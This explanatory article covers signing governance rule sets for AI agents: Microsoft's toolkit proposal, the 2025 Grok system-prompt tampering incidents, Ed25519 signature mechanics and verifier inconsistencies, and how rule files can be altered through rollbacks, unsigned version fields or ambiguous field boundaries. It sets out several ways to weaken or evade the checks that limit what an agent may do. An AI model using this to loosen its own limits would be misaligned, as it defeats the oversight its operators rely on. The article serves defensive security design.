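# Cryptographic signing of governance rules for AI systems

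## What is a signed rule set, and what problem does it solve?

Companies that run AI systems control them partly through written rules about which tools a system may use, how much money it may spend, and when it has to stop and ask a person. A rule set is the collection of these rules for one system, usually in machine-readable form. Many of the rules are stored in ordinary files that software reads when the system starts. A signed rule set comes with a digital signature, a short value that a person or organization computes from the rules with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Software that checks the signature before loading the rules can refuse a file that somebody has altered or that no accepted key holder approved. Software vendors have long protected updates this way, but the practice is new for AI rules, and most of what exists is proposals and recent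 open-source code.

### Files that anyone can change

Microsoft publishes an open-source project for companies that run AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as making payments or editing files. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the project's central component is a policy engine, a program that intercepts every action an agent attempts and checks it against the rules before it takes effect. Operators can write those rules in YAML, a plain-text format for configuration files, or in the policy languages Rego and Cedar.

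Microsoft's *ADR 0029*, a design record dated 29 May 2026, describes how rules get into the toolkit. A fixed set of templates comes with the software, and operators add all other rules informally, by copying files into a folder or building them into server images. The loader accepts any file that parses as valid YAML, without checking its signature, publisher or hash (a short digest of the file's contents). Parsing tests only the file's syntax, so a file that permits everything loads as readily as one that forbids everything. Anyone who can write to the folder, or tamper with a download in transit, can therefore silently change the rules for every agent in the deployment.

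The toolkit's marketplace component already used digital signatures for plug-ins, but nobody had yet connected them to the rule files. Microsoft described this vulnerability but cited no case of anyone exploiting it.

A year earlier, though, somebody did change the live rules of a widely used AI system without permission. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering questions on the social network X about baseball salaries, wrestling and the renaming of a streaming service with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* and 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quote xAI's explanation. It said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had modified Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that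 an operator places ahead of every conversation. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that the change had bypassed its code review for prompts. CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* reports that the company did not identify the employee.

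Nearly all of this account comes from xAI, but one outside observation fits it. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show and got the same material back. She told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), that a chatbot's answers normally vary, so Grok's near-identical ones suggested that someone had hard-coded an instruction. This was xAI's second such explanation in three months. In February, an instruction had made Grok censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone.

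xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-hosting site GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a monitoring team that works around the clock. The press reports mention no signature check among these measures. Whether one would have stopped the May change depends on where xAI had kept the key. Suppose that the servers refuse any prompt without a valid signature, and that only the review system can sign, after a second person has approved the text. An employee who writes a new prompt straight to the live system then leaves an unsigned file there, and the servers reject it. They would equally reject a prompt from an outside intruder with write access, or one that a faulty script had garbled.

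Signing does not stop an employee who holds the signing key, because any prompt that person signs will pass verification. It also does not stop someone who can replace the public key on the servers or switch off the check. xAI did not specify in its explanation whether the employee had any of this access, so nobody outside the company can tell whether signing would have made a difference. Requiring two or more key holders to sign (threshold signing) reduces the risk from insiders but slows changes.

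Grok's next failure showed that a published prompt can differ from the text the model runs on. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic material. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that xAI blamed an update to an "upstream code path" made on the evening of 7 July. The following week Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, noticed that a line xAI had blamed for the behaviour was missing from the history of its published prompts, which the company updated by hand. Either the public copy had fallen behind or other code had supplied the line. In both cases a signature on the published file would have verified while Grok ran on different text. A signature protects only the bytes it covers, so a prompt's signature has to cover the bytes that reach the model.

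### One rule, from author to running agent

Take a company whose agent pays invoices, and a finance director who wants a person to approve every payment above 1,000 dollars. Written for a policy engine, the rule might look like this:

```
action:     initiate_payment
condition:  amount > 1000
effect:     require_escalation
```

Real rules have more conditions. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file format for them and gives an example for a bank's payment agent. The agent may pay up to 2,000 to a known payee if the identity, device and risk checks pass. It must escalate any payment of 1,000 or more if the payee is new, and it may never pay anyone who matches a sanctions list.

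Once the rule is written, a tool computes its hash. SHA-256, the usual method, turns a file of any length into 32 bytes. If someone changes the limit from 1,000 to 10,000, the new hash looks unrelated to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

In Mavračić's scheme, the operator records the version number and hash of the rules in a registry at deployment. Mavračić leaves further cryptography to future work. Checking the rules against the recorded hash reveals accidental changes, as well as deliberate edits if the attacker cannot write to the registry. But computing a hash requires no secret, so an attacker who can write to both the rules and the registry can edit a rule, compute a new hash and overwrite the old one.

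The finance director's office therefore needs a key pair. It keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. In Ed25519, the signature scheme that Microsoft's toolkit uses, the public key is 32 bytes long and a signature is 64 bytes. Signing takes the private key and a message and produces a signature. Verification takes the public key, the message and the signature and returns yes or no. No known method can feasibly produce a valid signature on today's computers without the private key. Whoever signs the rule set is called its issuer.

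Under Microsoft's proposal, the issuer signs a manifest rather than signing the rule file directly. A tool writes the manifest, which lists every file with its SHA-256 hash and gives the publisher, name, version and creation date. The tool then puts the manifest into canonical form, one agreed sequence of bytes, so that two programs can't write the same content in different ways. The issuer signs this canonical form, so one signature covers any number of files. The files, manifest and signature travel together as a bundle, whether by web server, code repository or memory stick. The route doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the recipient can detect tampering.

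The verifier, a program on the machine that runs the agent, already holds the finance office's public key, or a fingerprint of it, which the operator installed by a separate route. A key that the verifier is configured to accept without another key certifying it is called a trust anchor. The separate route is essential because an attacker who could supply the key along with the bundle would supply his own. Microsoft's design keeps the fingerprints of accepted keys in a file called `trust.yaml`. The list starts empty, and no bundle loads until the operator adds a publisher.

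The verifier checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hash of each file and compares it with the hash listed in the manifest. It passes the rules to the policy engine only if every check succeeds. Otherwise it refuses to load them, which engineers call failing closed. Later the agent tries to pay an invoice for 1,500 dollars. Without using the signature again, the policy engine compares the amount with the limit, holds the payment and asks a person.

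Suppose an intruder gets write access to that machine and wants to raise the limit to 100,000. He edits the rule file, but its hash no longer matches the manifest. He updates the manifest to match, but then the issuer's signature is no longer valid. He signs the new manifest with his own key, but the verifier rejects the signature because that key isn't in `trust.yaml`. He then adds his key to `trust.yaml`, and the verifier accepts the altered rules.

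Microsoft's proposal leaves `trust.yaml` unsigned for now and relies on the platform to protect it, through measures such as file permissions or read-only server images. The loader records the file's hash at every start so that a change leaves a trace, and a signed version is planned for later. Signing therefore still depends on a well-guarded file, but it reduces what needs guarding from every rule file on every machine and every route between them to a short list of keys, the private keys behind them and the verifier.

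### Engine code, prompt text and training documents

Signatures work best for rules like the payment rule, which was code for a policy engine. The engine is separate from the AI model and applies the rule the same way whatever text the model produces. If every payment passes through the engine, checking the file is close to checking the limit that will apply.

The finance director could instead have put a sentence into the agent's system prompt: "Ask a person before you pay more than 1,000 dollars." An operator can sign that sentence just as easily, and the Grok case shows why one might want to. But the signature secures only the delivery of the instruction. The model takes it in as text, alongside the user's messages and any documents it has opened, and may misread it or follow a conflicting instruction. The same file can serve in both roles. Mavračić has enforcement software apply his cards,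 but he also expects agents to read them and work out which actions are allowed, so a model has to interpret a precise, machine-readable rule.

Developers also write documents for use in training, such as Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. They use these documents to produce or grade examples, and training on those examples adjusts the model's internal numbers. The trained system has no separate rule file for a verifier to check at startup. A signature on the document can show which version the developer issued, which may matter in a dispute, but it can't show whether training used that version or how much of it the model learned. A developer can also sign the finished model file, but that signature identifies the model, not the principles in it.

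### What a valid signature establishes

When the verifier accepts the payments bundle, it has established that the bytes are unchanged since signing and that the signer held a particular private key. A thief with a copy of the finance office's key can produce signatures that no verifier can tell from the real ones. A name inside the bundle does not by itself prove who signed it. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* documents the signature format used by that general-purpose policy engine. A signature may include an issuer's name and a creation time, but the software ignores both when it verifies the signature.

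The signature check doesn't test whether a rule is good. If the finance director types 10,000 by mistake and signs the rule, the signature still verifies. Microsoft's engineers evidently expect such mistakes, because their format for withdrawing a bundle lists "policy error" as a permitted reason, along with key theft.

A valid signature doesn't show that a rule is current either. Last year's bundle, with a limit of 5,000, still verifies, so the intruder on the payments machine could restore it without changing `trust.yaml`. Security engineers call this a rollback, and a verifier needs more information, such as a minimum version number, to detect it.

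The agent may still break a signed rule, because the signature check ends before the agent takes its first action. If the agent can reach the bank by a path that bypasses the policy engine, it can transfer more than the limit allows, even if the limit is validly signed.

### From software updates to agents

Software publishers faced this problem first. A computer that installs programs from a network needs a way to verify that the code came from its maker, so operating-system vendors and Linux distributions have signed their packages since the 1990s. The system comes with the public key, and its update program rejects any package that fails the signature check.

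Once companies began to keep rules separate from their programs, they began sending rules over networks too. Servers use Open Policy Agent to decide, for example, whether a user may read a record. It can fetch new rules from a remote server every few seconds and apply them without a restart, so anyone who controls the download controls the rules. Open Policy Agent therefore supports signed bundles of rules. It checks each bundle against a public key that the operator has configured separately, and if the check fails, it keeps its current bundle and reports an error. The sample signature in the documentation is timestamped June 2020, nearly six years before Microsoft's proposal.

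This is working software, but the protection is optional. If the operator has not configured a key, Open Policy Agent activates unsigned bundles. Several of its commands for testing rules before release do not verify signatures.

Microsoft's design for AI agents similarly uses an archive, a list of hashes, a signature over the list, and a key that the operator has chosen. It is stricter because no unsigned bundle would load. It would also limit what each publisher's rules may change, so that an operator could let an outside group adjust content filters but not the rules that forbid actions. The limits are there because Microsoft expects large companies to issue one baseline for all their agents, but also expects compliance specialists and researchers to share rule sets with strangers, as programmers already share code. In May 2026 the design was marked "proposed", and the code for bundles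 and trust lists was still listed as work to do.

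## How does an Ed25519 signature work, and can two verifiers disagree about one?

The verifier on the payments machine checks an equation between two points on a curve before it accepts the finance office's bundle. The equation is part of Ed25519, which Josefsson and Liusvaara (2017) specified for programmers in *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)*, better known as RFC 8032. Correct verifiers agree about every signature that an honest signer makes by following this specification. But a dishonest signer can make signatures that some current software libraries accept and others reject.

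### Keys, signatures and the verification equation

Ed25519 calculates with points on a curve, which are pairs of numbers (x, y) that satisfy a fixed equation. Adding two points by a certain formula gives another point on the curve. All users share one starting point, B, and sB means B added to itself s times. A computer can find sB almost instantly, even when s has 77 digits. Nobody knows a practical way for today's computers to recover s from sB.

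The multiples of B repeat every L steps, where L is a prime number slightly larger than 2^252, because L times B is the neutral point, which acts like zero. Signers can therefore replace any multiplier of B with its remainder after division by L, written "mod L".

To create a key pair, the finance office's software generates 32 random bytes as the private key. It hashes them with SHA-512, which works like SHA-256 but produces 64 bytes. The first half of the result, with a few bits set to fixed values, becomes the secret number s. The second half, called the prefix, also stays secret. The public key is the point A = sB.

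The software then signs a message M, which for a bundle is the manifest in canonical form:

```
r = H(prefix, M)        nonce: a secret number for this message
R = rB                  the point that goes into the signature
k = H(R, A, M)          challenge: anyone can recompute it
S = (r + k*s) mod L     response: only the holder of s can compute it
```

H means joining the inputs end to end, hashing them with SHA-512, and reading the output as a number. The signature consists of R and S, 32 bytes each.

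The verifier has A, M, R and S. It computes k itself and checks whether SB = R + kA, which doesn't require s. The two sides match for a genuine signature because the signer computed S as r + ks, so SB equals rB + k(sB), which is R + kA.

A forger could try to work backwards by picking S and k first and then solving the equation for R. But k has to be the hash of R, A and M, and he knows R only after he has picked k. The forgery would work only if that hash happened to equal the k he picked.

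### A worked example in small numbers

The same steps work with whole numbers modulo 23, where only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Multiplication replaces point addition, and powers of 2 replace multiples of B. Since 2^11 leaves a remainder of 1, the powers repeat every 11 steps, so 11 replaces L. This small example is insecure because anyone can list the 11 powers of 2 and find the secret. It also uses assumed challenge values, since a real hash would be far too large.

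Let the secret be 7. The public key is 2^7 = 128, which leaves 13. Let the nonce be 4, so R = 2^4 = 16. If the challenge is 5, then S = 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which leaves 6 after division by 11. The signature is (16, 6), and the verifier checks it like this:

```
left side:    2^6       = 64                leaves 18
right side:   16 * 13^5 = 16 * 4 = 64       leaves 18     accept
```

(13^5 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23.) Now suppose somebody changes the payment limit in the rules and the new manifest gives a challenge of 6. The left side is still 18, but the right side is now 4, because 13^6 leaves 6 and 16 × 6 = 96 leaves 4. The two sides don't match, so the verifier rejects the signature.

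### Why the nonce depends on the key and the message

Suppose the finance office signed both manifests with the same nonce, 4. The second signature would have S = 4 + 6 × 7 = 46, or 2 modulo 11. Anyone who saw both signatures could see that they share R = 16 and subtract the first S from the second, getting 2 − 6 = −4, or 7 modulo 11. Because the challenges differ by 1, this difference is the secret. If the challenges differed by another amount, the attacker would also have to divide by that amount modulo 11. The same method works on full-size keys.

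A signer who picks nonces at random therefore needs a good random number generator for every signature. Ed25519 avoids this by computing the nonce from a hash of the prefix and the message. A different message gives a different nonce, and an outsider who doesn't know the prefix can't compute it. The nonce must not leak in any other way either, since a single known nonce is enough to work out s from S. Josefsson and Liusvaara list not needing randomness for each signature among the scheme's advantages. An issuer's signing server needs good randomness only once, when it creates the key.

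Signing the same message twice gives the same nonce, which is harmless as long as the challenge is also the same. But the challenge also depends on the public key, and some libraries let the caller pass that in separately. An attacker who can get such a library to sign one manifest under two different public keys receives two signatures with the same R but different challenges, and can then do the subtraction above. *Double Public Key Signing Function Oracle Attack on EdDSA Software Implementations* (2023) analyses this attack. *Taming the Many EdDSAs*, a 2023 talk by Nikolaenko, Garillot and Chalkias, put the number of affected libraries at more than 50. A signing service can prevent the attack by computing the public key from the private key and ignoring any public key the caller supplies.

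### A second signature for the same rules

The toy signature (16, 17) satisfies the verification equation just as (16, 6) does. 2^11 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23, so 2^17 leaves the same remainder as 2^6, which is 18. Anyone can make this second signature without the secret key by adding 11 to 6. Likewise, anyone can add L to the S of a real signature, and the sum still fits into 32 bytes.

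RFC 8032 closes this gap by requiring verifiers to reject any S that is not smaller than L. Without this rule, signatures are malleable: an outsider can turn one valid signature into another for the same message and key. *Ed25519 Quirks*, an online explanation of the scheme's oddities, describes software with a looser test, which checks only that S is below 2^253. Because L is just above 2^252, most values of S + L pass that test.

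A malleable signature causes trouble when software uses it to identify a document, though it doesn't let anyone change the rules. Bitcoin used signatures this way in its early years, so the same payment could appear under two identifiers. If an operator withdraws a faulty bundle of rules by blocking the hash of the whole archive, signature included, an attacker can add L to S and give the same rules a hash that isn't blocked. Blocking the hash of the manifest alone avoids the problem. It is safer even when every verifier enforces S < L, because the holder of the private key can ignore the prescribed nonce and make any number of valid signatures for one manifest.

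### Signatures that only some verifiers accept

The curve has 8L points, of which only L are multiples of B. A few of the others have small order, meaning that adding together at most eight copies of one gives the neutral point. Cryptographers call these points and the neutral point small-order points. An honest signer uses only multiples of B, but a dishonest one can add a small-order point to R before computing the challenge.

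Whether the signature passes depends on which of two equations the verifier checks. RFC 8032 gives 8SB = 8R + 8kA as the main check. Multiplying by 8 turns any small-order point into the neutral point, so the point the signer added disappears and the signature passes. The RFC also allows verifiers to check SB = R + kA, without the factor of 8. In that case the added point remains and the signature fails.

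The toy has the same weakness with a factor of 2, since there are 22 nonzero remainders modulo 23. The number 22 is its small-order element, because 22 × 22 leaves 1. A dishonest signer multiplies R = 16 by 22, which leaves 7. If the challenge is again 5, S is still 6:

```
plain check:     18 against 7 * 4 = 28, which leaves 5       reject
both squared:    18^2 leaves 2, and 5^2 leaves 2             accept
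```

Cinal and Sobolewski (2025), in *On cofactored verification of EdDSA signatures*, call such signatures contentious. An outsider can't produce one by altering a genuine signature, because changing R changes the challenge, and computing a matching S then requires the secret key.

Cinal and Sobolewski also dispute the usual reading of the RFC, which describes the plain check as "sufficient, but not required". Most programmers have taken this to mean that they can use either equation. Cinal and Sobolewski argue that the wording is a mistake, and that a signature that passes the plain check is valid but one that fails it must still get the check with the factor 8. The history of FIPS 186-5, the US federal standard for signatures, only partly supports them. Its first public draft contained just the equation with the factor. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added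 the plain check after a commenter asked it to allow the simpler and more common method, which suggests that NIST did mean to allow it. Cinal and Sobolewski propose giving the plain check its own name, StrictEdDSA, and separate identifiers, so that every verifier could tell from a signature's label which equation to use.

Public keys can also cause disagreement. If the public key in the toy example is 1, the challenge drops out because every power of 1 is 1, and the equation becomes 2^S = R. The signature (18, 6) then passes for every message. The neutral point does the same on the real curve, and other small-order keys have nearly the same effect. Proper key generation never produces such a key, so somebody has to construct it on purpose. An issuer who registered one could attach a single signature to two different rule sets and later claim to have signed whichever suited him. Anyone else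 could also sign in his name.

Weak keys can also crash a verifier. In August 2026, werner reported (*Small-order Ed25519 public keys reach a fatal internal arithmetic assertion*) that libgcrypt, the library behind the encryption program GnuPG, aborted the process when it received a weak key. The attacker needed no valid signature. The developers' fix stops the crash but leaves it to the programs that call the library to reject the key. A crashed verifier loads no forged rules, but if it runs inside the agent's process, the agent stops too.

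Lastly, verifiers can disagree about how points are encoded as bytes. In the toy example, 13 could also be written as 36, because 36 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Similarly, a few curve points have a second, non-canonical 32-byte encoding. RFC 8032 tells verifiers to reject these encodings, but many libraries accept them. Ordinary keys have only one encoding, so this too is something people can exploit by deliberately constructing keys or signatures.

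### How libraries behave

Chalkias, Garillot and Nikolaenko (2020), in *Taming the many EdDSAs*, designed test signatures around such edge cases and ran them through some of the most popular Ed25519 libraries. Most did not comply with the standards bodies' latest recommendations. They also found that checking many signatures in one batch, which saves time, can give a different answer from checking them one by one, even within the same library. Batch verification multiplies each equation by a random number, and if the verifier leaves out the factor 8, a small-order point may or may not vanish, depending on that number.

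*Potential consensus divergence from Ed25519 edge cases* (hdevalence, 2020) describes a separate test that year by a developer of the cryptocurrency Zcash. It used 196 pairs of keys and signatures for a single message and reports that implementations differed from the specification and from each other. Even the same library could give different results depending on its version or the hardware it ran on. The widely used library libsodium changed its acceptance rules between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16, and Zcash had to stay on the older version for a time. The Go programming language's library gave different answers on IBM mainframes, where it used the processor's built-in signature hardware.

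Libraries have since documented these choices better, but they still differ. Go's developers keep a file of edge cases, the *ed25519vectors test* (2021), to detect any change in behaviour, even where that behaviour departs from the specification. Go uses the equation without the factor 8 but doesn't promise to keep its answers on these cases stable.

Programmers using ed25519-dalek, a common Rust library, can choose between two verification functions. The ordinary one, `verify`, rejects non-canonical encodings of R. According to the docs.rs copy of the source code, `verify_strict` also rejects weak keys, for which a signature can be valid for almost every message. *ed25519-dalek 2.2.0* on docs.rs recommends `verify_strict` to programmers who also want to exclude non-canonical keys.

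The word "strict" has no fixed meaning across libraries. In the Zig language's standard library, strict verification omits the factor 8, which the ordinary function includes. Both of ed25519-dalek's functions for single signatures omit the factor, so both may reject a signature that Zig's ordinary function accepts. A company that tells its teams to "use strict verification" could still end up with different rules in different products.

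### What this means for a fleet of agents

Most Ed25519 users can ignore these differences between verifiers, which don't affect the scheme's basic security, according to the README for a public set of edge-case tests on pkg.go.dev. They matter when many machines have to reach the same answer. Blockchains are the usual example, and a company that wants a thousand agents to follow one rule set has a milder version of the problem.

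Suppose 600 of a company's servers verify with the factor 8 and 400 without it. An ordinary bundle from the finance office loads on all of them. A bundle whose signature passes only with the factor 8 loads on the 600, while the other 400 keep their old rules or stop, depending on their configuration. Only someone with the private key can cause this split, so for a company that issues its own rules, it adds little to the damage a rogue key holder could already do.

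Disagreement between verifiers matters more when the issuer and the inspector are different parties. A supplier required to publish a tighter limit on payments could sign the new rules so that the inspector's software accepts them and the agents' software rejects them. The inspector would see a valid, published rule set while the agents continued under the old limit. I know of no case of this, and an inspector who asked the agents which manifest hash they had loaded would discover it.

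The company can easily prevent the split by writing down one acceptance rule, covering the equation, the bound on S, weak keys and encodings, and using one library version that implements it. If it needs several libraries, it can run the public edge-case tests against each of them before every upgrade. The test signatures in RFC 8032 won't reveal the differences, because honest signers made them. The operator should also reject weak keys when adding a publisher to `trust.yaml`. A verifier that checks one manifest at startup doesn't need batch verification, so it can avoid that source of inconsistency.

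A uniform rule also reveals less to attackers. Cinal and Sobolewski point out that an attacker can submit signatures on which libraries disagree, use the server's response to tell which library it runs, and then look for known bugs in that library.

### Ed25519 compared with RSA and ECDSA

Two older schemes, RSA and ECDSA, could do the same job. RSA relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Like Ed25519, ECDSA uses points on a curve, and its most common curve is P-256. With the key sizes below, RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519 offer roughly equal protection against today's computers. ML-DSA-65 is a newer scheme designed to withstand quantum computers.

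| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 |
| ECDSA with P-256 | 64, or 33 compressed | 64 |
| RSA with a 3,072-bit key | about 384 | 384 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| Ed25519 and ML-DSA-65 together | 1,984 | 3,373 |

Size hardly matters for a rule set that a machine loads once at startup, and how the schemes fail matters more. ECDSA needs a secret nonce for each signature, and its original form draws that nonce at random. Sony reused one when it signed software for the PlayStation 3, and in 2010 hackers announced that they had recovered the private key. Newer ECDSA software can derive the nonce from the key and the message, but an issuer has to make sure that its own software does. ECDSA signatures are also malleable unless the verifier adds a rule to prevent it. RSA needs no such nonce and is fast to verify, but careless checks of the padding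 around the hash have let attackers forge signatures.

Ed25519 is a sensible default for a new system. Josefsson and Liusvaara recommend it wherever 128-bit security is enough. At that level, the best known attack takes about 2^128 steps. P-256 or RSA makes sense when a company already keeps its keys in security hardware that doesn't support Ed25519, because protecting the keys well matters more than using a simpler equation.

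Josefsson and Liusvaara also advise against Ed25519ph, a variant that hashes the message before signing it, because unlike plain Ed25519, it doesn't stay secure if somebody finds two messages with the same hash. Plain Ed25519 only partly protects a bundle from matching hashes, because two rule files with the same SHA-256 hash could still be swapped under one signed manifest.

### Quantum computers and hybrid signatures

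A large enough quantum computer could work out s from the public key A, and could also break RSA and ECDSA. A longer key of the same kind would not help much. Josefsson and Liusvaara expect quantum computers to break Ed25519 and its larger relative Ed448 about equally. No publicly known machine is close to the required size.

The threat to signatures is less immediate than the threat to encryption. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, but a forged rule set is useful only if a verifier still accepts the old key when the forger becomes able to compute the private key from the public one. Early planning is still necessary for devices that will run for ten or fifteen years with a trust anchor that is hard to replace, and for companies that keep signed rules as evidence of what they approved. Once anyone can compute the private key, an old signature no longer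 proves who made it, unless a trustworthy record shows that it existed earlier.

NIST published the ML-DSA signature scheme as the standard FIPS 204 in August 2024. Its security relies on the difficulty of finding short vectors in grids with hundreds of dimensions, which nobody knows how to do quickly on a classical or quantum computer. ML-DSA-65 is the middle of the scheme's three sizes. NIST's draft transition plan of November 2024 would deprecate weaker keys, such as 2,048-bit RSA, after 2030 and disallow all RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519 signatures after 2035. The plan applies to US federal systems, but their suppliers have to follow it too.

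An issuer can prepare for quantum computers by signing the same manifest with Ed25519 and also with ML-DSA-65, a scheme designed to resist quantum attacks. The verifier accepts the bundle only if both signatures are valid, so a forger has to break both schemes. Keeping the Ed25519 signature guards against a flaw in ML-DSA or its software, which have been in use for far less time. NIST allows this hybrid arrangement but does not require it.

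The verifier's own configuration has to require both signatures. If the verifier relied on the bundle to declare which signatures it carries, a forger with a quantum computer would leave out the ML-DSA signature and forge the Ed25519 one. In Microsoft's design, this requirement would naturally go in `trust.yaml`, which would list two key fingerprints for each publisher and require a valid signature from each key. The ML-DSA signature adds 3,309 bytes, which is trivial next to most rule files. The larger burden is protecting a second private key, maintaining a second library, and making sure every verifier in the fleet handles another set of edge cases the same way.

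## What must the signature cover, and what should a verifier check before loading the rules?

The finance office's signature covers a string of bytes, but the same payment rule can be written as many different strings. The issuer and every verifier must therefore agree on which bytes represent the rule set. They must also agree on which facts about it, such as its version number, to include in those bytes, because anyone can change an unsigned fact.

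### Two texts with one meaning

JSON is a common text format for structured data. These two JSON texts contain the same payment rule:

```
{"limit": 1000, "action": "pay"}
{"action":"pay","limit":1000}
```

The order of fields and the spaces between them don't matter in JSON, so a program reads both texts as an action called "pay" with a limit of 1,000. But the first text is 32 bytes long and the second is 29, and SHA-256 gives them unrelated hashes. If the finance office signs the first text and a tool later saves the file in the second layout, the signature check fails even though nobody changed the rule. A few false alarms like that may tempt an operator to switch the check off.

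The issuer and the verifier can avoid this by putting the text into canonical form before they hash it. Open Policy Agent (OPA) does so for JSON and YAML files. It reads the file into a data structure, sorts the fields of every object alphabetically and hashes the result, so both texts above get the same hash. It hashes all other files byte for byte, including the rules, which are written in Rego. An extra space therefore changes the hash of a rule file but not of a data file.

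The drawback is that OPA has to interpret a data file before it can check it. Consider what an intruder could do with a repeated field:

```
{"action":"pay","limit":1000,"limit":100000}
```

The JSON standard doesn't specify which of the two limits a parser should keep. If the verifier's parser keeps the first and the policy engine's parser keeps the last, the verifier computes the same hash as for the rule the finance office signed, but the engine enforces a limit of 100,000. The attack works only if two parsers disagree, so a program that hashes the parsed data and then enforces that same data is safe from it.

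Microsoft hashes the raw bytes of every rule file and parses the YAML only after verification, because its engineers worried that two YAML parsers could produce different hashes for one file. The worry is reasonable, since an unquoted `no` means "false" in an older version of YAML and the text "no" in a newer one, and some programs treat any text as "true". Two engines may still read such a line differently, but hashing raw bytes keeps that difference from affecting the signature check. The drawback is that any change of layout, even a conversion between Windows and Linux line endings, changes the hash and makes verification fail. This should rarely happen by accident, since the files travel inside an archive.

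Microsoft's design converts only the manifest, a JSON file, to a canonical form, using RFC 8785 (also known as JCS). The SHA-256 hash of the canonical manifest is the bundle's content hash, which identifies the bundle in logs and block lists. A tool can re-indent the manifest without invalidating the signature, but changing one digit of a listed file hash makes the signature fail.

### A version number outside the signature

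A signature can't cover itself, so a format that stores the signature inside the rule file has to leave something out. mur_core's *signing.rs*, part of an open-source library that keeps an agent's rules in a file called a constitution, shows how this can go wrong. A shortened version of its sample file looks like this:

```
[identity]
version = "1.0.0"
checksum = ""
signed_by = ""
signature = ""

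[boundaries]
forbidden = ["rm -rf /", "DROP DATABASE"]
requires_approval = ["git push", "deploy *"]
```

Before hashing, the signing function removes every line of the identity section, including the version, although a comment in the code lists only the checksum, the signature and the signer's name. Anyone can therefore change the version from "1.0.0" to "2.0.0", and both the checksum and the signature still match.

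If a company tells its agents to refuse any constitution older than 2.0.0, an intruder could take last year's file, which has looser limits and a genuine signature, and change one digit of its version number. The signature would still verify, so the agents would accept the file. The signing code has no such version check of its own, so this gap does no damage until somebody adds one. The library's tests confirm that changing the checksum in the identity section leaves the hash unchanged, but none of them covers a change to the version.

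The same function also doesn't detect headings in double brackets, which TOML, the file's format, uses for lists of entries. If such a list came directly after the identity section, it would go unsigned too, though the sample file contains none. Removing only the three fields that change during signing would close both gaps, as would using a separate signature file, as OPA and Microsoft do.

Tampering with other metadata can do as much damage as tampering with a version number. An Open Policy Agent (OPA) bundle may declare "roots", the parts of the engine's data that it owns. When the bundle loads, OPA erases and overwrites everything under them. If the roots were unsigned, an intruder could widen a harmless bundle's roots so that loading it erased the company's sanctions list. OPA stores the roots in `.manifest`, hashes that file along with the rest of the bundle, and keeps the signed list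 of hashes in `.signatures.json`.

Signed metadata can still be false. In Microsoft's scheme, the issuer declares in the manifest which kinds of rules the bundle contains, but the verifier treats that declaration as advisory and checks the rules themselves to determine which kinds are present.

### Where one field ends and the next begins

Even when the signature covers every field, an intruder may be able to move the boundary between two of them. Imagine a format that signs a supplier's number and that supplier's payment limit by writing one directly after the other:

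```
supplier    limit     joined      joined with lengths
41          1000      411000      2:41,4:1000
4           11000     411000      1:4,5:11000
```

If the signed text joins fields with nothing to mark where each one ends, an intruder can change their values without invalidating the signature. For example, a limit of 1,000 for supplier 41 and a limit of 11,000 for supplier 4 both become 411000, so if the finance office signs the first, its signature is also valid for the second. Putting each field's length in front of it makes the two texts differ. A separator also works if it can't occur inside a field. JSON marks the boundaries with quotation marks, commas and field names.

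The open-source program agentkernel, which runs AI coding agents in isolated virtual machines, has a mild form of this weakness. Its signature covers the version number, then the expiry date as text, then the rules. The version number always takes up eight bytes, so where it ends is clear. But the date is optional, and nothing separates it from the rules.

If a bundle expires at the end of the year, an intruder can move the date from the expiry field to the front of the rules. The signed bytes don't change, so the signature still verifies, but the bundle no longer expires. The attack should still fail, because the rules now start with a date, which isn't valid in Cedar, the language they are written in. But the policy engine's parser would have to catch the error after the signature check had passed. A single separator after the date in the signed bytes would make the signature check itself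 fail.

### Three steps in Open Policy Agent

OPA's verifier first checks the signature on the list of files. It then checks that the bundle contains exactly the files on the list. Finally, it recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the listed hash. OPA activates the new bundle only if all three checks succeed.

Whether OPA performs these steps at all depends on the operator's settings. Open Policy Agent distinguishes four cases:

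| Bundle has a signature file | Operator configured a check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | loads without verification |
| no | yes | refused |
| yes | no | refused |
| yes | yes | depends on the three steps |

OPA won't load a signed bundle if the operator forgot to configure signature verification, which helps the operator notice the mistake. This doesn't stop an attacker, who can delete the signature file from the bundle, because OPA loads unsigned bundles when verification isn't configured. A signature is compulsory only if the operator configures OPA to require it.

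For bundles that OPA downloads, the key goes in the configuration file, but for bundles on the local disk, the operator has to name a key on the command line. A team that switches from downloaded to local bundles could lose the signature check without noticing.

The sample signature in the OPA documentation uses HS256, in which the signer and the verifier share one secret key, so anyone who can read the verifier's key can also sign bundles. The sample configuration uses RS256, which is safer here because it signs with a private RSA key and verifies with a separate public key. OPA also lets the issuer hash files with MD5 or SHA-1, but for both, researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same hash. An outside author could give the issuer one file of such a pair to sign and later swap in the other.

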